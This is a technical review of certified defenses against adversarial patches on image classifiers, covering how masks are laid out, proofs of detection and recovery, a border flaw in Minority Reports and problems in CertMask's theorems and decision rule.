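The attacker doesn't need that much control. Some masks leave very little of the patch visible, such as the mask at (0, 1), which leaves a single column of five pixels, but the attack works even if the predictions for those masks don't change. The lower right cell of every block holds a mask that starts at pixel 2 or later on both axes. There are 400 such masks, and each leaves at least 16 of the patch's 25 pixels visible. If the attacker changes just these 400 predictions to "3", no block can vote for "5", and the 324 blocks made up entirely of such masks vote for "3", even if the other 84 predictions all remain "5".

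The full version of the defense can fail in the same way. If the attacker controls the 483 predictions with high confidence, the uncorrupted prediction in the top left block has the lowest score for "3", so the rule drops it as an outlier and all 400 blocks vote for "3".

This breaks the proof, but it doesn't show that such a patch exists for a particular image. When McCoyd and colleagues attacked an undefended MNIST network with 6 × 6 patches, they succeeded on 45% of images, and on those images the attack worked at an average of 41 of the 529 possible positions. A corner may often be a poor place for a patch, since the digit is in the middle. But a certificate has to hold for every position, and the argument doesn't guarantee protection at the border.

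The published certificates remain valid for patches with at least two pixels between them and every edge of the image. If the patch can be anywhere in the image, the certified accuracies in the table may be too high. *PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) repeats the three CIFAR-10 results in a comparison with its own detection defense, without a caveat about the border.

### Letting masks overhang the border

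The Princeton INSPIRE Research Group suggests starting the masks at (−2, −2) instead of (0, 0). The part of a mask that falls outside the image has no effect, so the mask at −2 covers pixels 0 to 4, and the mask at −1 covers pixels 0 to 5. Together with the mask at 0, these give a patch at the left edge its three covering masks. The right edge likewise needs additional masks at 22 and 23.

The starts now run from −2 to 23, which gives 26 per axis. This makes 26² = 676 masks instead of 22² = 484, and so 40% more classifier runs. The voting grid grows to 24 × 24 = 576 blocks, one for each patch position, so the claim about the 3 × 3 block becomes true and the original proof works. An image now needs 576 votes for a certificate instead of 400, though the extra masks hide less of the picture than a full mask.

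Wrapping is another way to handle borders. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier defense that classifies small visible blocks of an image. When a block runs past one edge, it continues from the opposite edge. A wrapped mask would also hide a patch at the border, but it would needlessly cover pixels on the far side.

For any stride, the overhanging grid has masks at −(t − 1)s, then every s pixels up to the last multiple of s that is no greater than n − p. That makes

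k = ⌊(n − p)/s⌋ + t

masks per axis. With PatchCleanser's standard 64-pixel mask for a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, three covering masks per axis require a stride of 11, down from 33. That gives 17 + 3 = 20 masks per axis, or 400 in total rather than 36. Keeping the stride at 33 instead would take only 64 masks, but each would be 130 pixels wide, and a mask in the middle would hide a third of the image.

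### Performance with and without the fix

The Princeton INSPIRE Research Group compared the two versions on ImageNet, using the same stride for different numbers of covering masks. Voting over several masks improved performance significantly in the insecure version but changed it only slightly in the secure one. The notes contain no figures, and their author says Minority Reports had not received much time.

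Some arithmetic suggests why the insecure version did better. With n = 224, p = 32, s = 33 and t = 3, the masks are 130 pixels wide. The insecure version keeps every mask inside the image, so it has only four per axis, starting at 0, 33, 66 and 94. These form 2 × 2 = 4 blocks, so an image needs only four votes to be certified. With overhanging masks, there are eight per axis and 36 blocks. In the insecure version, however, only patches that start between 66 and 131 on both axes have three covering masks along each. These account for 66² = 4,356 of the 37,249 patch positions, or 12%. The unprotected border is up to (t − 1)s pixels wide on each side, which is 2 pixels at a stride of one and 66 pixels here.

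The secure result also needs some caution. According to the notes, the script pc_mr_experimental.py implements the fix. It uses the mask size p + ts − 1, but a copy of the repository has a sign error in the list of mask starts. For t = 3, the script adds masks at 2s and s where it should add them at −2s and −s. The right and bottom edges get their overhanging masks, but no mask starts to the left of 0 or above it, so the corner counterexample still works. The error is easy to miss because the total number of masks is correct. If the group ran its comparison with this code, the "secure" version was secure only at the right and bottom edges.

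The group then dropped the 3 × 3 vote and kept one covering mask per patch. Its simplified script produced the 74.3% certified accuracy for detection on ImageNet that Xiang and colleagues report for Minority Reports. The edge flaw doesn't affect that figure, because a grid with a mask flush against each border already covers every patch once.

Later detection defenses mostly make the same choice. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes mask sets with at least one covering mask per patch position as common practice. Zhou and colleagues describe a detection rule that issues a warning if even one masked prediction differs from the unmasked one. This rule does not tolerate the stray errors that the nine masks were meant to absorb, so it depends on a classifier that rarely makes them. Lyu and colleagues, however, still include coverage by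 several masks in their search for the smallest mask set.

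## What one covering mask proves about the final label

A patch can't affect the one prediction made with a mask covering it. How much that prediction guarantees about the final label depends on the rule that combines all the predictions and on how many masked copies of the clean image the classifier gets right.

### Detection with one mask at a time

*CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual detection rule, which returns the label predicted for the unmasked image and raises an alert if any one-mask prediction differs.

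Suppose a clean image x has the true label y and one-mask correctness. An attacker adds a patch to produce x′, and the mask C covers the patch. Then f(C(x′)) = f(C(x)) = y. If the patch changes the unmasked prediction to any label other than y, the prediction under C disagrees with it and triggers the alert. Every image with one-mask correctness therefore has a detection certificate.

A tester needs k² predictions to check this, or 36 for the standard grid. The voting grid in Minority Reports uses a less strict version of the same rule.

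However, an alert doesn't show which label to trust. If the classifier labels 35 masked copies "cat" and one "dog", the mask on the "dog" copy may have hidden the patch, or it may have hidden the cat's ears.

### Why one-mask correctness cannot give recovery

A two-pixel example shows that no rule can turn one-mask correctness into a recovery certificate. Each pixel is black (0) or white (1), and the attacker may change one of them, so n = 2 and p = 1. Two one-pixel masks cover both patch positions. The clean image (1, 1) has label A, and (0, 0) has label B. When a mask hides one pixel, the classifier returns A if the other pixel is white and B if it is black. A dot marks a hidden pixel.

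| Image | Left pixel hidden | Right pixel hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), clean, label A | (·, 1) gives A | (1, ·) gives A | (·, ·) |
| (0, 0), clean, label B | (·, 0) gives B | (0, ·) gives B | (·, ·) |
| (0, 1), attacked | (·, 1) gives A | (0, ·) gives B | (·, ·) |

Both clean images pass every one-mask test. But an attacker can turn (1, 1) into (0, 1) by changing the left pixel, and can turn (0, 0) into (0, 1) by changing the right one. The defender receives the same picture in both cases, so any label the defense returns is wrong in one of them. A better classifier or more computing time wouldn't help, because the picture doesn't show which clean image it came from. The defender can still detect the attack, because the predictions A and B disagree.

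Digits on a digital clock can have the same problem. An 8 and a 3 differ only in the two left segments. Switching off the upper left segment of an 8 gives the same shape as switching on the lower left segment of a 3. If either segment is hidden, you can still tell the digits apart by the other.

Covering each patch with more masks doesn't remove the conflict if the two pixels sit at opposite ends of a long strip, where no mask hides both. A one-round recovery rule such as the one Lyu and colleagues propose in *CertMask* therefore needs some condition beyond one-mask correctness.

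Two-mask correctness rules out the conflict. With both pixels hidden, the two clean images both become (·, ·). The classifier can return only one label for that picture, so at most one of the two images can pass the test.

The same reasoning works for images of any size. Suppose two clean images have different true labels, and an attacker can turn both into the same image x′ by placing a patch at P₁ on the first and at P₂ on the second. The clean images can then differ only inside P₁ and P₂. Some mask hides P₁ and some mask hides P₂, so the two images are identical under both masks and get the same label. That label is wrong for at least one of them, so that image fails the two-mask test.

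This removes the obstacle to recovery, but the defender still needs a procedure that finds the right label from the attacked image alone.

### Double masking, case by case

PatchCleanser's procedure, which Xiang and colleagues call double masking, starts by classifying the image under each mask in turn. The most frequent label is the majority label, and any mask that gives a different label is a disagreer. The procedure can then end in three ways:

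- Case I: there are no disagreers, and the defense returns the label that all the masks agree on.
- Case II: the defense takes each disagreer in turn, leaves that mask on the image and adds every mask in the set as a second one. If all these two-mask predictions agree, it returns their label.
- Case III: no disagreer passes this test, and the defense returns the majority label.

Xiang and colleagues illustrate this with a patched photograph of a dog. Most one-mask predictions are "cat", but one mask gives "dog" and another gives "fox". The "dog" mask hides the patch, so a second mask only hides a little more of the dog picture, and the label stays "dog" wherever the second mask is placed. The "fox" mask leaves the patch visible. When a second mask hides the patch, the prediction changes to "dog", and this disagreement eliminates "fox".

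When a first-round prediction disagrees with the majority, the second round includes applying the same mask again, which leaves the masked image unchanged. The two-mask predictions therefore always include that first-round label, and if they all agree, they agree on it. The procedure never classifies the unmasked image.

### Proof that the returned label is right

The theorem guarantees that double masking returns the true label y for every allowed patch if the mask set covers every allowed patch position and the clean image has two-mask correctness.

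Let C be a mask that hides the patch. Once C is on the image, the attacked and clean versions are identical, with or without a second mask. Two-mask correctness therefore gives three facts about the attacked image:

1. C alone gives y, because C paired with itself is one of the pairs in the test.
2. Any first mask followed by C gives y.
3. C followed by any second mask gives y.

Suppose the defense returned a wrong label. In Case I, all the one-mask predictions would be wrong, which contradicts the first fact. In Case II, some disagreer would give the same wrong label under every second mask, but one of those masks is C, which gives y by the second fact. In Case III, the majority label would be wrong. Since C gives y, it would be a disagreer, and by the third fact it would pass the second round. The defense would then have returned y in Case II and never reached Case III.

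The procedure always ends in one of these cases, so it always returns y. It does not need to raise an alert, and the proof does not require identifying C.

The proof's three arguments would also hold if any other label replaced the majority label as the reference. The proof therefore covers the version Zhou and colleagues describe in *MRCert*, which compares the one-mask predictions with the unmasked label and falls back on that label at the end. The majority label is still a sensible choice because, on a clean image with a few stray errors, it is usually right and leaves few disagreeing predictions to test.

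### When Case III gives the right answer

If a patch fools the classifier under only a few masks, the majority label is correct, the disagreers fail the second round, and the defense returns the right label through Case III. It can also return a wrong label through Case III if the clean image had no certificate. Zhou and colleagues therefore point out in *CrossCert* that the case that produced a label doesn't show whether the proof applies to it.

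A one-line change to the procedure makes the second round test every mask, not only the disagreers. The covering mask C is then always tested and passes, so an attacked version of a certified image never reaches Case III. The defense can therefore attach a warning to Case III. A warning proves that the picture is not an allowed attack on any certified image, but the absence of a warning doesn't prove that the label is right.

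*CrossCert* runs a second, different kind of recovery defense that takes a vote over small visible pieces of the image, and it raises an alert if the two defenses return different labels. If both hold a recovery certificate for the same label, no allowed patch can make them differ, so the user gets the right label with no alert. Zhou and colleagues certify this for up to 44.7% of ImageNet images. For other images, a certificate from just one of the two defenses can be enough to guarantee detection, because to avoid an alert the attacker would have to make both return the same wrong label, and the certified defense will still return the right one.

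### Why certification takes 666 predictions

The certification procedure of Xiang and colleagues goes through every first mask with every second mask, which makes 36 × 36 = 1,296 combinations. The order doesn't matter, because both orders cover the same pixels with the same grey. There are 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs of different masks, plus 36 cases of a mask paired with itself:

630 + 36 = 36 × 37 / 2 = 666.

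Saxena and colleagues compute these predictions once per image and use them for both certification and inference (the defense's normal operation). With k masks per side, there are k²(k² + 1)/2 predictions, so doubling k multiplies their number by almost 16.

This test is demanding even for an accurate classifier. If each of the 666 predictions had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, only about half the images would pass. In practice, errors cluster on difficult images, so the pass rate can be higher.

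Inference usually takes far fewer predictions. On a clean image where all the masked predictions agree, the defense stops after 36. Each disagreer adds at most 35 more, since the prediction with its own mask is already known. If a patch fools the classifier under every mask except the one that hides it, there is one disagreer, and the defense needs 36 + 35 = 71 predictions.

An attacker can slow the defense even on a certified image, though the image still gets the right label. If two labels split the first round 18 to 18, the second round may have to test 18 disagreeing masks, for a total of up to 513 predictions. The maximum of 666 requires 36 different labels in the first round. These totals assume that the program stores its results, because following the published pseudocode literally would repeat many predictions.

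### Challenger masking

Xiang and colleagues also give a second-round procedure, called challenger masking, that takes much less computation in the worst case. After the first round, the program picks one mask at random as the candidate. It then picks a mask with a different label as the challenger and classifies the image with both masks applied. If the result matches the challenger's label, the program discards the candidate and the challenger takes its place. Otherwise, it discards the challenger. This continues until the remaining masks all have the same label.

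The certificate is the same as for double masking. Whenever C is compared with a mask that gives a wrong label, the two-mask prediction is y, because C hides the patch. C therefore replaces the candidate if it is the challenger and stays in place if it is already the candidate. The program never discards C, so the one label left at the end must be y.

Each comparison removes one mask, so there can be at most 35 comparisons. The total is at most 36 + 35 = 71 predictions, compared with 666 for double masking. In general, the worst-case number of predictions grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square.

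Challenger masking is slightly less accurate than double masking on clean images. Double masking accepts a disagreer's label only if all the second masks agree with it. In challenger masking, a candidate loses only if the two-mask prediction equals the challenger's label, so a wrong candidate survives when the classifier returns a third label. This affects only images without two-mask correctness. Xiang and colleagues prefer double masking for its accuracy. Both procedures have the same certified accuracy because they rely on the same test.

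### How tight the certificate is

Two-mask correctness requires more than the proof needs for any one patch position, because the proof uses only the pairs that include C. With 36 masks, that is 36 of the 666 pairs.

A mask is reliable if the classifier gives the clean image its true label when that mask is paired with each mask in the set, including itself. A patch position is safe if at least one reliable mask hides it. *PatchDEMUX* proves an equivalent lemma, that a reliable mask protects every patch position inside it. The whole image is safe if the reliable masks together hide every patch position.

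On PatchCleanser's standard grid, the new test certifies exactly the same images as two-mask correctness, even though its definition allows some masks to be unreliable. Along each axis, the only patch positions hidden by more than one mask are the five that the last two masks both hide. When the two axes are combined, each of the 36 masks therefore hides at least one position that no other mask hides. If any mask is unreliable, that position is unprotected, so the test requires all 36 to be reliable, which is the same condition as two-mask correctness.

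The same holds for any PatchCleanser grid with the shortest permitted mask, m = p + s − 1. Only the last two masks on an axis can cover the same patch, and each still covers at least one patch position that the other does not.

The finer test can offer a gain only when some mask is redundant. On the six-pixel strip with a two-pixel patch, three-pixel masks at 0, 2 and 3 cover every patch position, so adding a mask at 1 is redundant. If the classifier is wrong under the mask at 1 alone but right for the other nine combinations, the image fails two-mask correctness. Double masking still returns the right label, because the three reliable masks cover every position. But the defender could also remove the mask at 1, which would leave six combinations to check instead of ten.

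The certificate also can't be made tighter without more information about the classifier. Suppose A is the only mask that hides some patch position, and the clean image gets the right label under A alone but a wrong label z under A and B together. In the worst case, an attacker who puts the patch in that position can make every prediction without A equal z. The first round then gives 35 predictions of z and one of the true label. In the second round, adding B to A gives z, so the defense rejects the true label and returns z through Case III. If the clean image instead gets z under A alone, all 36 first-round predictions are z, and the defense returns z in Case I.

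Real attackers may not have that much control. Xiang and colleagues compared the certificate with actual attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. Patches tried at ten random locations, with 200 rounds of optimization, reduced an undefended vision transformer's accuracy to 0%. PatchCleanser classified 69.9% of the images correctly under the same attack, against a certified accuracy of 63.6%. Under a weaker attack, with one location and 100 rounds, its accuracy was 77.2%. Its accuracy against the best possible attack on these images therefore lies between 63.6% and 69.9%. It could be well below 69.9%, because the researchers optimized the patches against the undefended network and not against double masking.

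### One patch and several labels

The test for individual positions is useful when an image fails the full certificate. Suppose just one pair of masks gives a wrong label, and both masks come from the first four rows and columns of the standard grid. Then 2 × 33² = 2,178 of the 37,249 positions lose protection, and the proof still covers about 94% of them. This helps little when the image has a single label, since an attacker who knows the grid will choose an unprotected position. But if an image has several labels, one patch may not be able to attack them all.

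*PatchDEMUX* uses this by treating each kind of object as a separate yes-or-no question and running double masking on each. In its example, a street scene contains a dog, a bicycle and people. None of the three labels has a full certificate, so the simple method can't guarantee that any of them will remain. But the dog and the bicycle are vulnerable only near the bottom left corner, and the people only near the top. A single patch can't be in both places, so at least one of the three labels must remain.

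The paper calls this calculation location-aware certification. For each label without a certificate, the program marks both masks of every pair that gives a wrong answer. It then counts how many labels have a mark at each mask. The highest count is the largest number of present objects that one patch could make the classifier miss, and a similar count limits how many absent objects the patch could make it report. The program needs the full set of marks, so it must check every pair, whereas ordinary certification stops at the first wrong one.

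Counting unprotected labels by mask instead of by patch position loses nothing on this grid, because each mask is the only one that covers at least one patch position. At any such position, the number of unprotected labels equals the count for that mask.

On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object, location-aware certification raised certified average precision from 41.8% to 44.9% for a patch covering 2% of the image. Average precision averages precision (the share of reported objects that are really there) across levels of recall (the share of real objects that the classifier reports). At 50% certified recall, certified precision rose from 51.0% to 56.0%.

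The 44.9% is conservative because it combines the worst patch position for missed objects with the worst one for false reports, and these may be different places. The result is 46.0% against an attacker who only wants to hide objects and 49.5% against one who only wants to add false ones.

### The price of recovery

Xiang and colleagues compared detection and recovery on ImageNet, using the same masks and a patch covering 2% of the image. Minority Reports certified 74.3% of images for detection, while PatchCleanser certified 62.1% for recovery.

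With the same masks and classifier, the recovery figure can't be higher than the detection figure. Two-mask correctness includes one-mask correctness, so every image with a recovery certificate also qualifies for a detection certificate. The gap of about 12 points consists of images that the classifier labels correctly under any one mask but not under every pair. They make up about one in six of the images certified for detection.

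That comparison leaves out clean images. Detection certifies the most images when any disagreement sets off an alert. Under that rule, a clean image gets the right label without an alert only if it passes every one-mask test, so clean accuracy can't exceed certified accuracy. By this reasoning, about a quarter of clean images would end in an alert or a wrong label at the 74.3% setting. PatchCleanser labels every image and gets 83.9% of the clean ones right. When Xiang and colleagues adjusted Minority Reports to a clean accuracy of about 84%, detection certified about 60% of images, roughly as many as recovery with PatchCleanser. Recovery took many more predictions to certify each image.

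The four-mask check in *MRCert* also guarantees a certificate for every patched version of an image, but it requires much more computation. With 36 masks, it would have to test 66,711 mask combinations. Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods on ImageNet with 32-pixel patches, using the same network throughout. Ordinary two-mask recovery certified 53.4% of clean images, but only 15.6% passed the four-mask check.

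## The fewest masks that suffice, and CertMask's claim of optimality

PatchCleanser's standard grid hides any 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image with 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide. A short proof shows that no other arrangement of masks this size, even one with staggered rows, can do it with fewer.

### The exact minimum

The patch can start at 193 places along each axis, and one mask hides 33 consecutive ones, so two patches hidden by the same mask start at most 32 pixels apart. Patches that start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 165 are at least 33 pixels apart. No mask can hide two of them, so a strip needs at least six masks.

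Combining each of the six horizontal starts with each of the six vertical ones gives 36 patch positions in the image. Any two of them are at least 33 pixels apart along at least one axis. Again, no mask can hide two of them, so every covering mask set has at least 36 masks.

The same argument works for other sizes. A mask hides m − p + 1 consecutive starts, so starts spaced m − p + 1 apart can never share a mask. Between 0 and n − p there is room for ⌈(n − p + 1)/(m − p + 1)⌉ of them. The ordinary grid with stride s = m − p + 1 has exactly this many masks per side. The minimum is therefore

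⌈(n − p + 1)/(m − p + 1)⌉².

The proof holds for any arrangement of masks, not just a grid. Masks can be staggered or hang over the edge of the image, as long as each is a single upright square of side m. Counting positions alone would give a weaker lower bound of 35 masks, because each mask hides 33² = 1,089 of the 37,249 positions.

PatchCleanser's budget formula always sets m = p + s − 1, so every grid it produces has the fewest masks possible for its mask size. A defender who wants fewer masks has to use larger ones.

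If every patch must be covered by t masks, each of the 36 spaced positions needs t masks of its own, so the minimum is 36t. Repeating the whole grid t times reaches that minimum, but the repeats are pointless because the classifier always gives the same label to the same masked picture.

### CertMask's version of the problem

Lyu and colleagues ask the same question in CertMask and get a larger number. They take each mask's effective coverage interval, the stretch of length m − p where a patch's center must lie for the mask to hide the patch, and lay these intervals end to end from one edge of the image to the other.

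For square images, patches and masks, their main results are as follows:

- Theorem 2: a strip needs at least ⌈n/(m − p)⌉ masks.
- Theorem 3: an image needs at least t⌈n²/(m − p)²⌉ masks for every patch to have t covering masks.
- Theorem 4: repeating the single-cover grid t times takes at most twice as many masks as the bound in Theorem 3.

They call this repetition replicated tiling. Their other method, offset tiling, splits t into two factors and shortens the stride instead. For six covering masks, the factors are three horizontally and two vertically, so the horizontal stride is a third of the effective coverage interval and the vertical stride is half of it.

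CertMask's masks wrap around at the image edges, so it avoids the corner error in Minority Reports. CertMask classifies each masked copy once, with no second round.

### Seven masks where six are enough

With n = 224, p = 32 and m = 64, Theorem 2 gives 224/32 = 7 masks per axis, or 49 for the image. The standard grid needs only six per axis, so the theorem is false as a lower bound.

The mistake is at the edges, because a 32-pixel patch inside the image can't have its center within 16 pixels of one. The center has to lie between 16 and 208, a range of 192 pixels that six intervals of 32 pixels cover exactly. Lyu and colleagues argue that fewer than seven masks must leave some segment between 0 and 224 uncovered, and that a patch centered there would escape. But with these six masks, the uncovered segments are the outer 16 pixels on each side, where no center can be.

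The threat model places the patch inside the image, but the theorem would still fail if the patch could extend beyond the frame. The visible part would fit inside a full-sized patch within the image, and the six masks hide every such patch.

The error is easy to see when the mask is as large as the image. One mask then hides everything, but the formula gives ⌈224/192⌉ = 2 masks per axis, or four in total.

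Seven would be the right number if the two ends of the strip were joined, so that a patch could wrap around from one edge to the other. The strip would then have 224 patch positions instead of 193, and ⌈224/33⌉ = 7.

The error undermines the claim of optimality but not the coverage, because 49 masks laid out in this way do hide every patch. It also affects Theorem 4, which compares replicated tiling with a bound that isn't the true minimum. With masks as large as the image, replicated tiling uses four times as many masks as necessary. With 33-pixel masks and 32-pixel patches, it uses 224 per side where 97 are enough, so it uses more than five times as many as necessary over the whole image.

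A second problem with Theorem 3 is that its proof rounds up too early. The proof shows that the number of masks is at least t × n²/(m − p)², but then rounds n²/(m − p)² up before multiplying by t, instead of rounding the product. Offset tiling can use fewer masks than the resulting bound. If the image is one and a half times as long as the effective coverage interval, covering each patch with four masks (two along each axis) takes 3 × 3 = 9 masks, while Theorem 3 gives a minimum of 4 × ⌈2.25⌉ = 12.

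### The number of predictions

For the main ImageNet result, Lyu and colleagues use 48-pixel masks against a patch covering 2% of the image, which is 32 pixels wide. The effective coverage interval is 16 pixels long. Offset tiling with three covering masks horizontally and two vertically therefore takes

(3 × 224/16) × (2 × 224/16) = 42 × 28 = 1,176

masks, and as many predictions per image.

The CertMask paper presents its defense as needing much less computation than PatchCleanser, because the computation grows linearly with the number of masks rather than quadratically. That comparison leaves out how many masks each defense uses, as well as PatchCleanser's challenger masking, whose computation grows no faster than CertMask's. The table applies the formulas to a 32-pixel patch.

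| Method | Mask side | Masks | Most predictions per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, double masking | 64 | 36 | 666 |
| PatchCleanser, challenger masking | 64 | 36 | 71 |
| PatchCleanser, double masking | 48 | 144 | 10,440 |
| PatchCleanser, challenger masking | 48 | 144 | 287 |
| One round, one covering mask per patch | 48 | 144 | 144 |
| CertMask, six covering masks per patch | 48 | 1,176 | 1,176 |

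With masks of the same size, CertMask takes far fewer predictions than the worst case of double masking. But challenger masking takes even fewer, and it has a proof of recovery. On a clean image where all the masks agree, the standard grid needs only 36 predictions. At the 16.7 milliseconds per prediction that Xiang and colleagues measured, 1,176 predictions made one at a time would take about 20 seconds. Lyu and colleagues give neither the number of masks in their experiments nor any running times.

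Even covering every patch with six masks takes only 6 × 12² = 864 masks, not 1,176. This is the exact minimum, and a set of 864 different masks can reach it if masks are allowed to hang over the image's edges. The horizontal positions are three copies of the sequence 0, 17, 34, ..., 187, shifted left by 0, 5 and 10 pixels. The vertical positions are two copies of the same sequence, shifted up by 0 and 8 pixels. Combining the 36 horizontal positions with the 24 vertical ones gives 864 masks. Each patch is covered by at least three horizontal positions and two vertical ones, and therefore by at least six masks.

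For the smallest patch in the paper, which covers 0.4% of a CIFAR-10 image enlarged to 224 pixels, the formula requires more masks than the patch has possible positions. The patch is about 14 pixels wide and the mask is 16, so the effective coverage interval is only 2 pixels long. Offset tiling would then take 336 × 224 = 75,264 masks for 211² = 44,521 positions. The horizontal stride would be two thirds of a pixel, so many masks would coincide. Lyu and colleagues don't explain how they round such strides.

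### Testing the decision rule

CertMask still has to choose a label from these predictions, and Lyu and colleagues give the rule in a figure caption. If all the predictions agree, CertMask returns their label. If they disagree and one class appears exactly t times, it returns that class as the certified prediction. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

Suppose the clean image shows a dog and has one-mask correctness, and exactly six of the 1,176 masks hide the patch. If the attacker changes all the other predictions to "cat", there are 1,170 votes for "cat" and six for "dog". Only "dog" has exactly six votes, so the defense returns the right label.

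An attacker who knows the rule can leave one more prediction unchanged. "Dog" then gets seven votes and "cat" gets 1,169. No class has exactly six votes, so the defense returns the majority label, "cat", without an alert. One-mask correctness therefore doesn't guarantee recovery under this rule. The attacker can also choose which wrong label the defense treats as certified. With seven votes for "dog", six for "fox" and 1,163 for "cat", the rule returns "fox".

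Like the earlier proofs, this assumes the attacker can control every prediction in which part of the patch is visible. A real patch may be less powerful, so the extra correct vote could easily appear by accident. Some masks leave only one row or column of the patch's pixels uncovered, and a strip that thin will often be too small to change the label.

At some positions the attacker doesn't need an extra vote, because more than six masks hide the patch. The masks here are 8 pixels apart vertically, and each hides a patch at 17 consecutive vertical starting positions. When the top of the patch lines up with the top of a mask, three vertical mask positions hide it instead of two. This happens at 25 of the 193 vertical patch positions. For each of the three vertical mask positions, at least three horizontal ones work, so at least nine masks hide the patch. "Dog" then gets at least nine votes,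 so it can't have exactly six.

Changing "exactly six" to "at least six" wouldn't help, because "cat" has more than six votes too. The two-pixel example already showed that no rule works for every image with one-mask correctness.

Requiring two-mask correctness would not make a single round of voting safe either. An attacker might put a patch in the top left corner of a dog photograph and another in the bottom right corner of a cat photograph, where both clean images have two-mask correctness. In the worst case, the attacker can make both attacked images produce "dog" under every mask that covers the top left patch location and "cat" under every other mask. A rule that uses only these one-mask predictions must give both images the same label, which is wrong for one of them. PatchCleanser can distinguish the two images because it applies second masks to the attacked image.

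One round of voting can work when the attacker can influence only a few votes, as in defenses that classify small visible pieces of the image. With small masks, the attacker can influence most of the votes, and here may control 1,170 of 1,176.

### What the 75.5% probably measures

On ImageNet with a 2% patch, Lyu and colleagues report higher certified accuracy than PatchCleanser for all three types of network they tested.

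| Network | CertMask, clean | CertMask, certified | PatchCleanser, clean | PatchCleanser, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 84.5% | 75.5% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| ResNet | 81.7% | 69.8% | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| ResMLP | 80.0% | 69.8% | 79.4% | 53.8% |

The abstract presents the vision transformer's 13.4-point difference as the largest gain, although the differences for the other two networks are larger. On CIFAR-10 with a 2.4% patch, the vision transformer's certified accuracy is 96.4%, compared with 89.1% for PatchCleanser.

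Lyu and colleagues define certified accuracy as the share of images for which "our certification procedure verifies prediction invariance" against any allowed patch. But neither the AAAI version nor the extended version gives this procedure or links to any code. In the abstract, they promise a proof that the coverage condition is sufficient for certification, but their four theorems are about where the masks go, and none of them shows that the decision rule returns the right label.

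CertMask's results look like what a one-mask test would give. Minority Reports reached 74.3% for detection with the same type of network and the same patch size, using 64-pixel masks that each hide 8.2% of the image. CertMask's 48-pixel masks each hide 4.6%, so a slightly higher detection figure would not be surprising, even though there are more masks to pass.

Published recovery figures are considerably lower. Lyu and colleagues list 64.9% for MSGreedyCutout, which they describe as the strongest earlier certified defense that uses a vision transformer. Zhou and colleagues list 53.4% for two-mask recovery and between 38.3% and 41.4% for three recovery defenses that classify small visible pieces of the image. These defenses don't all use the same network, so the comparison is only approximate. Detection figures can also fall below 70%, such as the 67.1% that Huang and colleagues reported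 for PatchCensor with a 32-pixel patch.

Lyu and colleagues attribute CertMask's gain partly to hiding less of the image, since it applies one mask at a time and PatchCleanser applies two. The usual test for detection also applies one mask at a time, and the usual test for recovery applies two. Lyu and colleagues also say CertMask avoids failures caused by PatchCleanser's random masking, but PatchCleanser uses a fixed list of masks and its double masking has no random step.

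Most likely, 75.5% is the share of images with one-mask correctness. It would then be a reasonable detection result, but comparing it with PatchCleanser's 62.1% for recovery would be misleading. This can't be confirmed without the certification procedure or the code. CertMask as described doesn't provide detection either, because its rule never raises an alert. Raising an alert at any disagreement would fix that, but under this reading clean accuracy would fall from 84.5% to 75.5%.

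The results for large patches are also hard to explain. Lyu and colleagues report that CertMask certifies about 66.8% of ImageNet images when the patch is 130 pixels wide, while PatchCleanser certifies nearly none. A mask that hides such a patch covers at least a third of the image. Yet when Lyu and colleagues tested different mask sizes, certified accuracy had already fallen to about 62% with 120-pixel masks. Xiang and colleagues reported 20.5% certified accuracy for PatchCleanser with a 112-pixel patch.

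Two later papers on masking defenses don't cite CertMask, so neither checks its results. Zhou and colleagues treat PatchCURE as the leading masking defense, and in November 2026 Saxena and colleagues still used two-mask correctness to certify recovery. Authors can miss a paper for many reasons, so the missing citations are little evidence of whether CertMask's results are right.

### More covering masks, fewer certificates

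Lyu and colleagues also varied how many masks cover each patch. They used offset tiling, a vision transformer, 56-pixel masks and a patch covering 3% of each ImageNet image.

| Covering masks per patch, t | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 78.6% |
| 2 | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 82.5% | 76.2% |
| 4 | 83.4% | 74.9% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 75.7% |
| 6 | 84.5% | 74.0% |

Certified accuracy is highest with a single covering mask per patch (t = 1). A one-mask test would produce this pattern, because at higher t an image has to keep its correct label under many more masks of the same size. For a 39-pixel patch, the formula gives 14 × 14 = 196 masks for t = 1 and 40 × 27 = 1,080 for t = 6.

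Clean accuracy rises with t, and the decision rule explains this better than Lyu and colleagues' claim that a higher t reduces the number of masks. By their own formula, a higher t increases the number. With t = 1, a class that gets exactly one vote wins, so a clean picture with 195 votes for "dog" and one for "cat" gets the label "cat". With t = 6, a stray label wins this way only if it gets exactly six votes, so most clean images with a few errors get the majority label. At t = 6, the rule lowers clean accuracy very little from the undefended network's 84.8%.

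Replicated tiling with t = 6 provides a check on these figures. With the same network, patch and mask size, it has a clean accuracy of 82.0% and a certified accuracy of 78.6%, exactly the same as a single covering mask. The results should match because duplicating the masks multiplies every vote count by six. A class therefore has exactly six votes whenever it had exactly one before, and the majority stays the same.

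Lyu and colleagues attribute replicated tiling's advantage over offset tiling (78.6% against 74.0%) to a fixed layout that hides fewer important parts of the image. A simpler explanation is that replicated tiling has only 196 different masks, while offset tiling has 1,080. Running each of the 196 masks six times takes 1,176 predictions and adds no information.

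## Experiments that vary the number and size of masks

Once the patch bound is set, the defender mainly chooses how many masks to use, which determines how large each mask must be. Xiang and colleagues measured the effect of this choice for PatchCleanser on 5,000 randomly selected ImageNet test images. They used a vision transformer and a patch covering 2% of the image (32 pixels wide), and varied the grid from 4 to 36 masks.

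| | 4 masks | 36 masks |
|---|---|---|
| Mask side | 128 pixels | 64 pixels |
| Pairs of masks to pass | 10 | 666 |
| Certified accuracy (recovery) | 44.3% | 62.2% |
| Clean accuracy | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| Time per clean image | 78.8 ms | 672.4 ms |

Certified accuracy rose steeply, then leveled off. Xiang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, an easier ten-class subset of ImageNet.

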